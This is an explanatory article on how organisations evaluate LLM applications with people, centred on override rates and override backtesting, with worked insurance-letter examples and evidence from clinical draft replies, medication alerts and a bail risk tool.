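# Human evaluation of LLM applications: override backtesting, case review, red teaming, A/B tests and focus groups

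## What is being tested, and what people add to the test

Human evaluation of LLM applications uses people's judgement and behaviour to find out whether a product built around a large language model (LLM) does its job. An LLM is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to write text in reply to an instruction. The LLM application is the whole product or workflow around it, including its prompts, data sources, interface and users. Organisations that run such applications rely on five main methods. They check past overrides against later outcomes (override backtesting). An override is when a user rejects or materially changes what the application produced. They also grade samples of answers (case review), try to make the system fail (red teaming), compare two versions of it (A/B testing), and bring together small groups of people with a shared background to discuss it (focus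 groups).

Model developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People seldom do the scoring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, while 13.0% used human ratings.

### The model and the application

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an application. An input filter screens what the user types. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions on tone, style and topics to avoid. A retrieval step picks relevant passages from an outside knowledge base and passes them to the model with the user's request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes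 a response, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. A team can change any of the other parts without changing the model. It can also train the model further on examples from the task, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* suggests for work full of jargon, such as legal briefs, when prompts and retrieval aren't enough.

For example, an insurer might use an assistant to draft 10,000 claim letters a month. For each claim, the application fetches the policy wording and file notes, adds the company's instructions on tone and legal phrasing, and passes everything to a model that the insurer rents from a supplier. A claims handler then sends the draft unchanged, edits it, or writes a new letter. The letter the customer receives depends on the model, but also on whether the retrieval step found this year's policy or last year's, and on whether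 a handler with a long queue noticed a wrong payment figure.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write this dependence as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and C is the context (users, task and oversight). They give the example of two clinical tools that share one model, so testing the model alone cannot distinguish them. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the reply. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything.

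The pair of tools is a thought experiment, but the same paper also has data. The researchers collected 180 transcripts from three models under four kinds of scaffolding. Coders who did not know which scaffolding had been used scored how much each response helped the user check it. A prompt that explicitly required such help raised one model's score to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged. So a team cannot assume that a prompt that improves one model will improve another by the same amount.

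The effect of a change also doesn't carry over reliably from one product to another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes one configuration change tried on three deployments that classified what users wanted. It raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on the first, lowered it by 3.4 on the second and made no difference on the third. Some of the paper's comparisons use small samples or single runs, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the fact that the effect changed direction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a controlled comparison of scaffolds, the software loops that turn models into agents. It similarly concludes that a comparison of two models' published scores under different scaffolds is "close to uninterpretable as a model comparison".

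### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence about an application

Most public benchmarks measure models' general abilities, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out, and teams that build applications have to write their own tests. Even when a benchmark covers the right subject, its tasks rarely resemble the application's actual work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The mix of questions can also change how models rank. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) re-weighted a large pool of test questions to suit an English legal chatbot, a different model ranked first.

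The gap is larger when the result depends on a person using the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups comes from the tool or from chance, and statistics can estimate how much chance could account for.

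When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary information. Participants then did not adopt many of the correct suggestions, and fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained a relevant condition. The control group, which was not assigned a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

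Benchmark scores did not predict this. The researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while the participants who used it succeeded less than 20% of the time. A benchmark without users could not have detected this gap. Simulated patients, played by another LLM, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. The three models are now old and the participants were acting out an illness, so the size of the gap may well differ for a current product with real patients.

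### Experts, ground truth and samples

People take part in an evaluation as users, whose behaviour is part of what the test measures, or as judges of the output. The judges are often subject matter experts, people with professional knowledge of the task, such as physicians or claims handlers. ARIA, an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used both users and judges in a pilot with seven applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that testers held dialogues with the applications and then filled in questionnaires, and that annotators assessed the dialogues.

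Experts also supply the ground truth, the answer that graders treat as correct. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors used the finished scenarios to list the relevant conditions. For business applications, a column in MIT Sloan Management Review recommends a simpler approach: running a few hundred representative questions through the application, examining every output by hand with help from actual end users, and correcting the wrong ones. For free text, this process doesn't guarantee correct outputs, although the column says it does. Two experienced handlers at the invented insurer could write different but acceptable letters about the same burst pipe, and could disagree about whether a third was acceptable.

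Nobody can read all 10,000 drafts closely, so reviewers read a sample chosen to represent them all. In a simple random sample, every draft has the same chance of selection, so reviewers can't skew the result by picking the short letters or the ones that drew complaints. Random sampling is different from random assignment, which determines which version of a system each user or case receives. A study can use one without the other.

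A sample gives an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a share p in a random sample of n cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a reviewer at the invented insurer grades 200 randomly chosen drafts and accepts 180. The acceptance rate is 90%, with an interval from about 86% to 94%, or 8,600 to 9,400 acceptable drafts in the month. To halve the interval's width, the reviewer would have to grade four times as many drafts. Benchmark authors often leave out this kind of estimate. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

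The right interval depends on what the number is used for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because it also has to allow for chance in which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. The insurer in the example cares about next month's letters, so it needs the population interval.

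### Reliability and validity

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for a careless reviewer or a badly chosen standard. Researchers describe those problems with two terms borrowed from the social sciences.

Reliability is whether another reviewer, or another run, would give the same result. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, divides it into stability over time, agreement between different versions of the evaluation, and agreement among the parts of one evaluation. With LLM applications, some of the inconsistency comes from the system itself. In the medical experiment, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. An average score can hide this inconsistency, and a tester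 who runs each case only once cannot see it. NIST compared two groups of reasoning tasks, on each of which a set of models scored about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models tended to give consistent results when a question was repeated. On questions about formal logic, the same model was more likely to succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Validity is the match between the measure and the thing that matters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of automated graders, explains it through two kinds of measurement error. Random error scatters scores around the true value and averages out with more data. Systematic error pushes all the scores the same way, so collecting more data makes the wrong answer look more precise without correcting it. If reviewers at the invented insurer grade letters for courtesy and clear English, they may agree almost perfectly and still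 pass a polite, clear letter that wrongly denies a claim.

Grynets and colleagues encountered a validity problem in software that converts databases from one system to another. They checked 216 converted units against the original database's behaviour and could show that 108 were correct. The application's own success figures were higher.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to see how organisations test applications in practice. The Foundation's main report on the pilot, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, covers 17 applications, whose owners worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve served the organisations' own staff and five served outside users. Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop, meaning a person between the output and its use, like the claims handler in the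 invented example.

The owners chose which risks to test for. Fifteen applications were tested for inaccurate or incomplete output, nine for breaking rules specific to their use, and nine for unsafe content. Ready-made benchmarks were used only a little, mostly to check for general hazards such as toxic language, because no public test set covers a company's internal documents. Thirteen of the 17 participants said that finding suitable test data was a major difficulty.

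Human reviewers graded outputs for 13 or 14 of the applications, and LLM judges (language models used as graders) did so for 13 or 14. Both counts are given as ranges because the AI Verify Foundation's text and table differ by one. The human reviewers handled small, specialised tests and checked the automated scores. Subject matter experts also helped to choose risks, define measures, label data and interpret results, and the foundation found that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes.

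One of its examples shows why a measure needs expert review. A standard score for summaries may give equal weight to every key fact in the source. But in a colonoscopy report, the number of polyps can matter so much that getting it wrong makes the summary useless, however well it scores on the other facts.

Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens of thousands or more. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks. Tests of that size can find common faults but give little information about rare ones. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% level), which for the invented insurer would mean 100 bad letters a month. Catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the pilot's report puts the number at about 10,000,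 and IMDA repeats the figure, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how organisations test, not of how well the applications worked. The participants were volunteers with applications in use or close to it, and probably took more care than most. A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

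### The five methods

There is no universal pass mark for applications, and IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own. The choice of method depends on the question and on whether the application already has users. A/B testing has two rows below, one for live tests and one for offline tests.

| Method | Question | Who takes part | Needs a live system? | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override backtesting | When users overrode or accepted the output, who was right? | Users in their daily work, then blind reviewers | Yes | Override rate; share of overrides that later evidence supports |
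| Case review | How good are the answers against a reference or written standard? | Subject matter experts | No, past or constructed cases will do | Share of acceptable answers, with a confidence interval; list of error types |
| Red teaming | How can the system fail, and how easily? | Testers, security specialists, subject matter experts | No, a test copy will do | Attack success rate; recorded failures to fix |
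| A/B test (live) | Which version leads to better results in use? | Users or cases, assigned at random | Yes | Difference in outcomes, with a confidence interval |
| Side-by-side comparison (offline form of A/B testing) | Which of two answers to the same input is better? | Reviewers who see both answers | No | Share of comparisons that each version wins |
| Focus group | How do people with a shared background understand and receive the output? | A small group and a moderator | No, sample outputs will do | Themes, objections, suggested wording |

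Some practitioners call both forms A/B testing, while IMDA uses the name only for comparisons with real users. The two forms can give different results. Reviewers at the invented insurer might prefer the warmer of two letters, but a live test might show that customers who receive it call more often to ask whether the company will pay.

Before launch, an organisation has no overrides to study and no users to assign to A/B test groups, so it has to begin with the offline methods. It can still prepare for the others by planning what to record. MIT Sloan Management Review advises teams to log the details of every user interaction from the first day, and the AI Verify Foundation suggests watching where users ignore or overrule the output to learn what a bad outcome looks like. For the invented insurer, a useful log would hold the draft, the passages behind it, the version of the application, the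 handler's action and the letter sent. Without the letter, the log would not show whether the handler had corrected a payment figure or moved a comma.

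## Override records: how often users reject or change the output

An override record is a log of whether users accepted, edited or rejected each output. It covers every case, while reviewers can read only a sample, and it is easy to collect because users create it as they work. A team can use it to calculate the override rate, the share of outputs that users rejected or materially changed. The rate depends heavily on how the team counts overrides, and the same rate can have several causes.

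### What to log

The hypothetical insurer's log would record each draft and the letter sent, whether the handler opened the draft, whether they sent it unchanged, edited it or discarded it, their reason, and the time they spent.

Override records should log reading time and writing time separately, because writing time alone can suggest a saving that doesn't exist. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Dutch academic hospital where GPT-4 drafted replies to patients. Clinicians saw the draft beside the patient's message and chose to start from it or from a blank reply. Those who kept at least a tenth of the draft wrote for a median of 74 seconds, against 88 seconds for those who started from blank. But they also took longer to begin writing, 53 seconds against 34, and the total time was about the same (153 and 157 seconds).

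The reason for an override is the hardest part of the record to collect well. A short list of reasons works better than a free-text box if its options point to different fixes. The insurer's list might offer "wrong fact", "missing information", "wrong tone" and "claim changed after drafting". The last option matters because a handler can discard a good draft when the customer phones with new information.

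### How the definition changes the rate

The basic formula is

override rate = overrides ÷ outputs that a user had the chance to override.

Suppose the insurer's application writes 10,000 drafts in a month. Handlers never open 1,000 of them, because the customer withdrew the claim or a colleague settled it by phone. They send 3,600 unchanged, change only the wording of 3,000, correct or add facts in 1,500, and discard 900.

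| What counts as an override | Drafts in the denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the draft | Opened | 900 / 9,000 | 10% |
| Discarding it or changing its substance | Opened | 2,400 / 9,000 | 27% |
| Discarding it or making any edit | Opened | 5,400 / 9,000 | 60% |
| Discarding it or changing its substance | All | 2,400 / 10,000 | 24% |
| Anything except sending it unchanged | All | 6,400 / 10,000 | 64% |

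The second row fits the usual meaning of an override because it leaves out cosmetic edits and drafts that nobody saw. The other rows also describe the month accurately, so a manager who reads "10%" in one report and "60%" in another might wrongly conclude that the application got much worse.

The Dutch data show a similar spread. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started 390 from a blank page, an override rate of 42%. They started the other 529 from the draft, but only 227 of those kept 10% or more of its text, by the researchers' measure. If the remaining 302 also count as overrides, the rate is 75%. The researchers suspected that some clinicians had opened the draft by accident when they meant to start from a blank page.

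The choice of denominator can matter even more. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used the AI's drafts 19.4% of the time. The AI wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% is almost certainly a share of answered messages, since otherwise nearly every reply would have used a draft. In that case, staff used about 4% of all drafts. The share of answered messages is the better guide to draft quality, while the share of all drafts is more useful for deciding whether the AI should write so many, since unneeded drafts add to what staff have to read.

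### Changes of style and changes of substance

The easiest way to measure an edit is to count the words that the draft and the final text share. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used two standard scores for this, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, which run from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical texts. Replies that clinicians had started from a blank page still had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.16, presumably because replies to the same question tend to share some words. For the 302 replies that counted as near-total rewrites, the median was 0.01 on BLEU-1 but 0.58 on ROUGE-1. The researchers applied their 10% cutoff to BLEU-1. A cutoff of 0.5 on ROUGE-1 would have reclassified at least half of those replies, so the 75% override rate is much less certain than the 42%.

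Neither score measures how much a change matters. In an example from the same study, the draft told a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and it would be best to send a sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy about the stomach flu, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what might follow if the result was high. The sympathy added more words than the change from three weeks to four, but the longer wait is the change that affects the test.

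Some edits reflect the user's taste. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), physicians who commented on the drafted replies disagreed about their tone. Some found it "overly nice", while one said the empathy made sending the message feel better. Two such physicians could edit equally good drafts at very different rates.

Other edits adapt a correct answer to local conditions. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some of the model's drafts directly, and revised others by giving the model instructions. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing fitted them to local practice and to what patients expected. At the insurer, a handler might add the name of the approved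 repair firm in the customer's town to a correct draft. The team could prevent that edit by adding a list of firms to the knowledge base. In the study, giving the model instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors, so a log should record which method the user chose.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes a measure that compares content instead of words. It takes a reply written by an expert, splits it into sentences, and has an LLM judge look for matching content in the draft. This produces three counts: matches (M), content the clinician would have to delete (D), and content the clinician would have to add (A). They combine into one score,

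F1 = 2M ÷ (2M + D + A).

Suppose a draft to one of the insurer's customers makes ten points. The handler keeps six, deletes four and adds two. The score is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. The separate counts are more useful than the score, because many deletions suggest that the drafts are padded, while many additions suggest that the application lacks information.

A team can estimate edits before launch by comparing the AI's replies with ones people have already written. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that did this, drawing on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers tested six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and found that the AI's answers often differed from the clinicians'. This kind of comparison probably overstates how much clinicians would edit in live use, because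 a busy clinician may accept an adequate sentence that they would never have written.

### How banks came to track overrides

Banks dealt with overrides long before LLMs. When a statistical model rates a borrower, a loan officer may change the rating based on information the model didn't use. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, told banks in 2006 to identify such overrides and track their performance separately. A bank can then compare default rates between borrowers whose ratings were overridden and those whose ratings were not.

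The rule remains in the current version, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and in force since January 2023. It requires banks to monitor cases where someone overrode the model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input, and to name the staff who may approve such changes. Altered inputs are easy to miss in an LLM application. A handler who dislikes a draft might add a line to the file notes, ask for a new draft and send it unchanged. If the log keeps only the last draft, it will record an acceptance.

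US bank regulators treat any override as a sign that the model has some limitation or isn't working as intended. This view appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The document is the attachment to the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The regulators wrote that a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve the results. A bank can calculate the override rate from its log, but it needs later outcomes to tell whether overrides improved the results.

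The same attachment explains why a model can have problems even when few users complain. Users tend to challenge the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. If the insurer paid handlers by the number of claims they closed, they might correct drafts likely to prolong the correspondence but leave unchanged those that end it too early.

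On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened, but no longer mentions overrides. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and tells banks to rely on their own risk management to choose controls for such tools. The guidance therefore doesn't tell US banks to count how often staff rewrite letters drafted by an LLM.

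The reasoning from 2011 is still useful, but it doesn't transfer perfectly to letters. A credit rating is a single grade, so any change to it is obvious, and the borrower eventually repays or defaults. A handler can change a letter in many ways, and often nothing that happens later shows whether the change was right.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

The longest research record on overrides comes from hospitals, whose prescribing software is much simpler than an LLM. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against rules about allergies, doses and interactions with other drugs, and shows an alert if it breaks one. The doctor overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Depending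 on the study, reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescriptions from 2009 to 2011. Doctors overrode 52.6% of alerts overall, but the results for individual types of alert are more informative:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
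| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute (formulary) | 85.0% | 57% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with nearly all the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones. Anyone who saw only the override rates would have missed that the hospital needed fewer allergy alerts and more attention to the kidney alerts.

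A common explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop reading them. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for a working definition of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews and found only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

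Ray and colleagues also use Nanji's outpatient data to question the fatigue explanation. The override rate varied a good deal between types of alert, whereas it should have been similar for all of them if tired doctors were dismissing everything. Doctors inappropriately overrode many drug interaction alerts, though these did not have the highest override rate. They may have underestimated those warnings, perhaps because of bad design. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer warnings, which could hide some that mattered.

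A log can miss overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, chosen from 20 types that doctors often overrode. According to the log, doctors had overridden 200 and complied with 182. The researchers then checked whether the same patient had received the same prescription within 48 hours, and counted 355 overrides (92.9%). At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore overrides. Many doctors had cancelled the order and then entered it again.

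The team's earlier study of the same department reported an override rate of 61.9% from logs alone. Part of the gap between 61.9% and 92.9% comes from the choice of alerts and new software rules, so the count within the 382 cases is better evidence of the effect of the 48-hour check. The insurer would have a similar problem if a handler sent a draft unchanged and posted a correction two days later. It would have to keep logging each claim for a while after the first letter.

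The reviewers in Seoul considered only 28 of the 382 alerts clinically appropriate, and they approved of 92.4% of the doctors' responses. So the high override rate was mostly due to poor alerts. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. Agreement among the reviewers about the responses was only fair, so these figures are approximate.

### Drafted replies and coding agents

The data on LLM applications are newer and mostly come from drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of such drafts, most of which used simulated messages or old ones with names removed. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they did use. Yet evaluators often rated AI replies as highly as clinicians' own, or higher. Even a good draft can go unused when the reply is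 quick to write. In the Dutch hospital, replies that clinicians started from blank had a median length of 34 words, and someone who can write that in a minute and a half gains little from a draft.

Override rates can still help a team see whether a change worked. In the New York study, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the team refined the prompts. The study was observational, so some of the rise may have come from staff getting used to the tool.

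An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. At the Dutch hospital, neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft, and oncologists only 21%. Every specialty had the same prompts, and the researchers suggest that prompts written for each specialty might help. The New York study's lead author, Soumik Mandal, likewise calls for tailored implementation in NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But rates from small groups are uncertain. The oncologists' figure comes from 15 of 70 replies, so the 95% interval is about 12% to 31%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several replies may have come from the same doctor. The Dutch and New York data also date from 2023 and 2024, and clinicians may well change less in drafts from newer models.

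Coding tools make the choice of denominator harder. When a tool suggests the next line of code, a programmer can accept the line and delete it a minute later. A coding agent works through a task in many steps and may ask permission for each. The user can refuse a step, interrupt the agent, or discard the finished work. If an agent asks for permission 40 times and the user agrees every time but then discards the result, the override rate is 0% if the team counts steps and 100% if it counts tasks. Many users also turn off some permission requests. The team should exclude those steps from the denominator, because the user had no chance to refuse them.

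### Why the same rate can have different causes

A change in the mix of cases can change the override rate even if the application stays the same. Suppose the insurer's handlers override 10% of drafts about simple claims and 40% of drafts about disputed ones. In a month with 5,000 of each, the rate is 25%. If the next month brings 8,000 simple claims and 2,000 disputed ones, the rate falls to 16%, although the drafts are no better. Reporting the two kinds of claim separately, or recalculating each month's rate with a fixed mix, avoids mistaking this drop for an improvement.

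The override rate also depends on the mix of users. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 584 prescribers received 4,120 alerts about kidney function and overrode 78.2% of them. A group of 40 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those, which raised the overall rate. The other prescribers averaged 70%. The 40 may have been tired of the alerts, or may have treated more patients whose kidney problems they already knew well. Reviewers considered only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, so familiarity with the patients is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

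Fatigue can also raise or lower the override rate, depending on which action takes the least effort. A tired doctor dismisses an alert, which raises the rate, while a tired claims handler sends a draft unchanged, which lowers it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also lowers the rate for drafts. A fall in an insurer's override rate during its busiest month therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its letters have improved.

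The design of the screen also affects how much effort an override takes. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians could choose a blank reply as easily as the draft, and they couldn't send the draft without reviewing it. If the insurer instead put a "send" button under each draft and required a written explanation for every new letter, handlers would probably let more clumsy paragraphs through. Asking for reasons can therefore discourage the overrides that the team wants to count. The team can limit this effect by asking about a random sample of overrides, after the handler has sent the letter.

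Good drafts produce a low override rate too, and the insurer can look in the rest of the log for some clues about whether they are the cause. If the application makes more mistakes on disputed claims than on simple ones, handlers who read carefully should make more substantive changes to the disputed ones. If they change both equally rarely, and send long letters a few seconds after opening them, they probably aren't reading them. Ray and colleagues suggest a stricter test for alerts, which they have not yet tried. They would measure how often users respond appropriately, establish a baseline, and look for a lasting fall that other causes can't explain. The insurer could do the same with its drafts, but it would need someone to judge which responses were appropriate.

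## Override backtesting: whether the user or the system was right

Override backtesting checks whether the user or the system was right. A team samples past outputs, both overridden and accepted, and checks each one against a later outcome or has someone grade it blind. The team can then see how often users were right to override the application and how many of its errors they accepted.

### The procedure

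Reviewers need the claim file as it stood when the application wrote the draft, as well as the logged draft and the final letter. Otherwise they may blame the application for leaving out facts that arrived later. The team should count overrides marked "claim changed after drafting" separately, because those overrides were sensible and the drafts weren't at fault.

The next step is to find out which outputs were wrong. For some tasks, such as predicting which claims will close within a month, the team only has to wait. Letters seldom have such a clear outcome, since a customer who is wrongly refused may never appeal. The insurer would therefore ask experienced handlers to grade the drafts against a written standard. These reviewers shouldn't know whether a colleague overrode a draft, because they would probably look harder for faults if they knew it had been rejected.

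The team randomly samples overridden and accepted drafts separately, then shuffles the two samples together for review. If users override 8% of drafts, a single random sample of 600 drafts would contain only about 48 overrides, too few to say much about them.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a later month the handlers at the invented insurer open all 10,000 drafts and override 800. Reviewers grade 200 of the overridden drafts and find 120 (60%) materially wrong, meaning the error could change what the customer receives or does. At that rate, about 480 of the 800 are wrong. They also grade 400 of the 9,200 accepted drafts and find 20 (5%) materially wrong, which projects to about 460 of the 9,200.

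| | Draft materially wrong | Draft right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Accepted | 460 | 8,740 | 9,200 |
| Total | 940 | 9,060 | 10,000 |

The table gives two measures:

share of overrides that were justified = 480 ÷ 800 = 60%

share of errors caught = 480 ÷ 940 = 51%.

Nobody could have worked out from the 8% override rate that handlers caught about half of the errors. The same rate would fit a month in which they caught nearly all of them, or one in which they overrode drafts at random. Random overrides would have caught about 8% of the errors, or 75 of the 940. The handlers did far better than that, but they still missed almost as many errors as they caught. (The 460 is a rough estimate, because it depends on only 20 letters.)

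The second measure, the catch rate, is easy to get wrong if you forget to scale up the samples. The reviewers read one in four of the overridden drafts but only one in 23 of the accepted ones, so each caught error in the sample represents about four in the full month, and each missed error represents about 23. The reviewers found 140 wrong drafts, 120 of which handlers had overridden, but the 86% catch rate this gives is too high because it ignores the difference in sampling.

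An override also doesn't guarantee a correct letter, since a handler might soften the tone of a draft but leave a wrong payment figure in place. The reviewers would therefore grade the final letters too. Suppose that 10 of the 120 wrong drafts led to letters that were still wrong, and that handlers replaced 5 of the 80 correct drafts with wrong letters. Over the month, handlers would have left about 40 wrong drafts uncorrected and replaced about 20 correct ones with wrong letters. Adding the 460 wrong drafts they accepted gives about 520 wrong letters, compared with 940 if the insurer had sent every draft unchanged.

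### When the outcome depends on the decision

Blind review suits letters because the reviewer can read both the draft and the letter the handler sent. A team that relies on real outcomes usually sees only what followed from the action taken. If a handler replaces a refusal with an offer to pay, the insurer will never learn whether the customer would have appealed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the label, meaning the outcome that shows whether a decision was right, exists only for cases in which someone made a particular choice.

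Bail decisions have the same problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. A risk-scoring tool recommended whether to release each defendant before trial or detain them. It added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and was not an LLM. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

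The law required the judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. When a judge detained someone whom the tool would have released, nobody could observe whether the tool was right, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Depending on what the researchers assumed about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

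The researchers got round this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. They took all the defendants whose risk score was at or below a certain cutoff. Some judges had released nearly all of these defendants, and others fewer. The researchers plotted misconduct against the release rate for each judge and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone in this group, as the tool would have done.

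They repeated this for many cutoffs, so that they could compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Without this step, a lenient judge would look worse than the tool just for releasing more people. The final measure for each judge was

Δ = misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released − estimated rate if the tool had released the same share.

A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

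The good and bad judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate could not have distinguished them. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. However, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which were in the good 10%. An insurer that ranked its handlers this way would probably have the same problem, and fewer cases to work with.

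*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, a UK Government Communications guide to introducing AI at work, says that 90% of judges' overrides of bail recommendations added bias. If the guide is citing this study, it misquotes the result, because the 90% is a share of judges rather than overrides and refers to accuracy rather than bias.

The hypothetical insurer could use the same design if it assigns claims to handlers by rota. The complaint rate for handlers who send almost every draft unchanged would be roughly the rate for drafts sent without edits. The comparison would fail if supervisors gave the hardest claims to the most experienced handlers. The insurer would also need an outcome measure that covers most of what it wants from a letter. Complaints are a poor candidate because a customer can be satisfied with a letter that pays too much.

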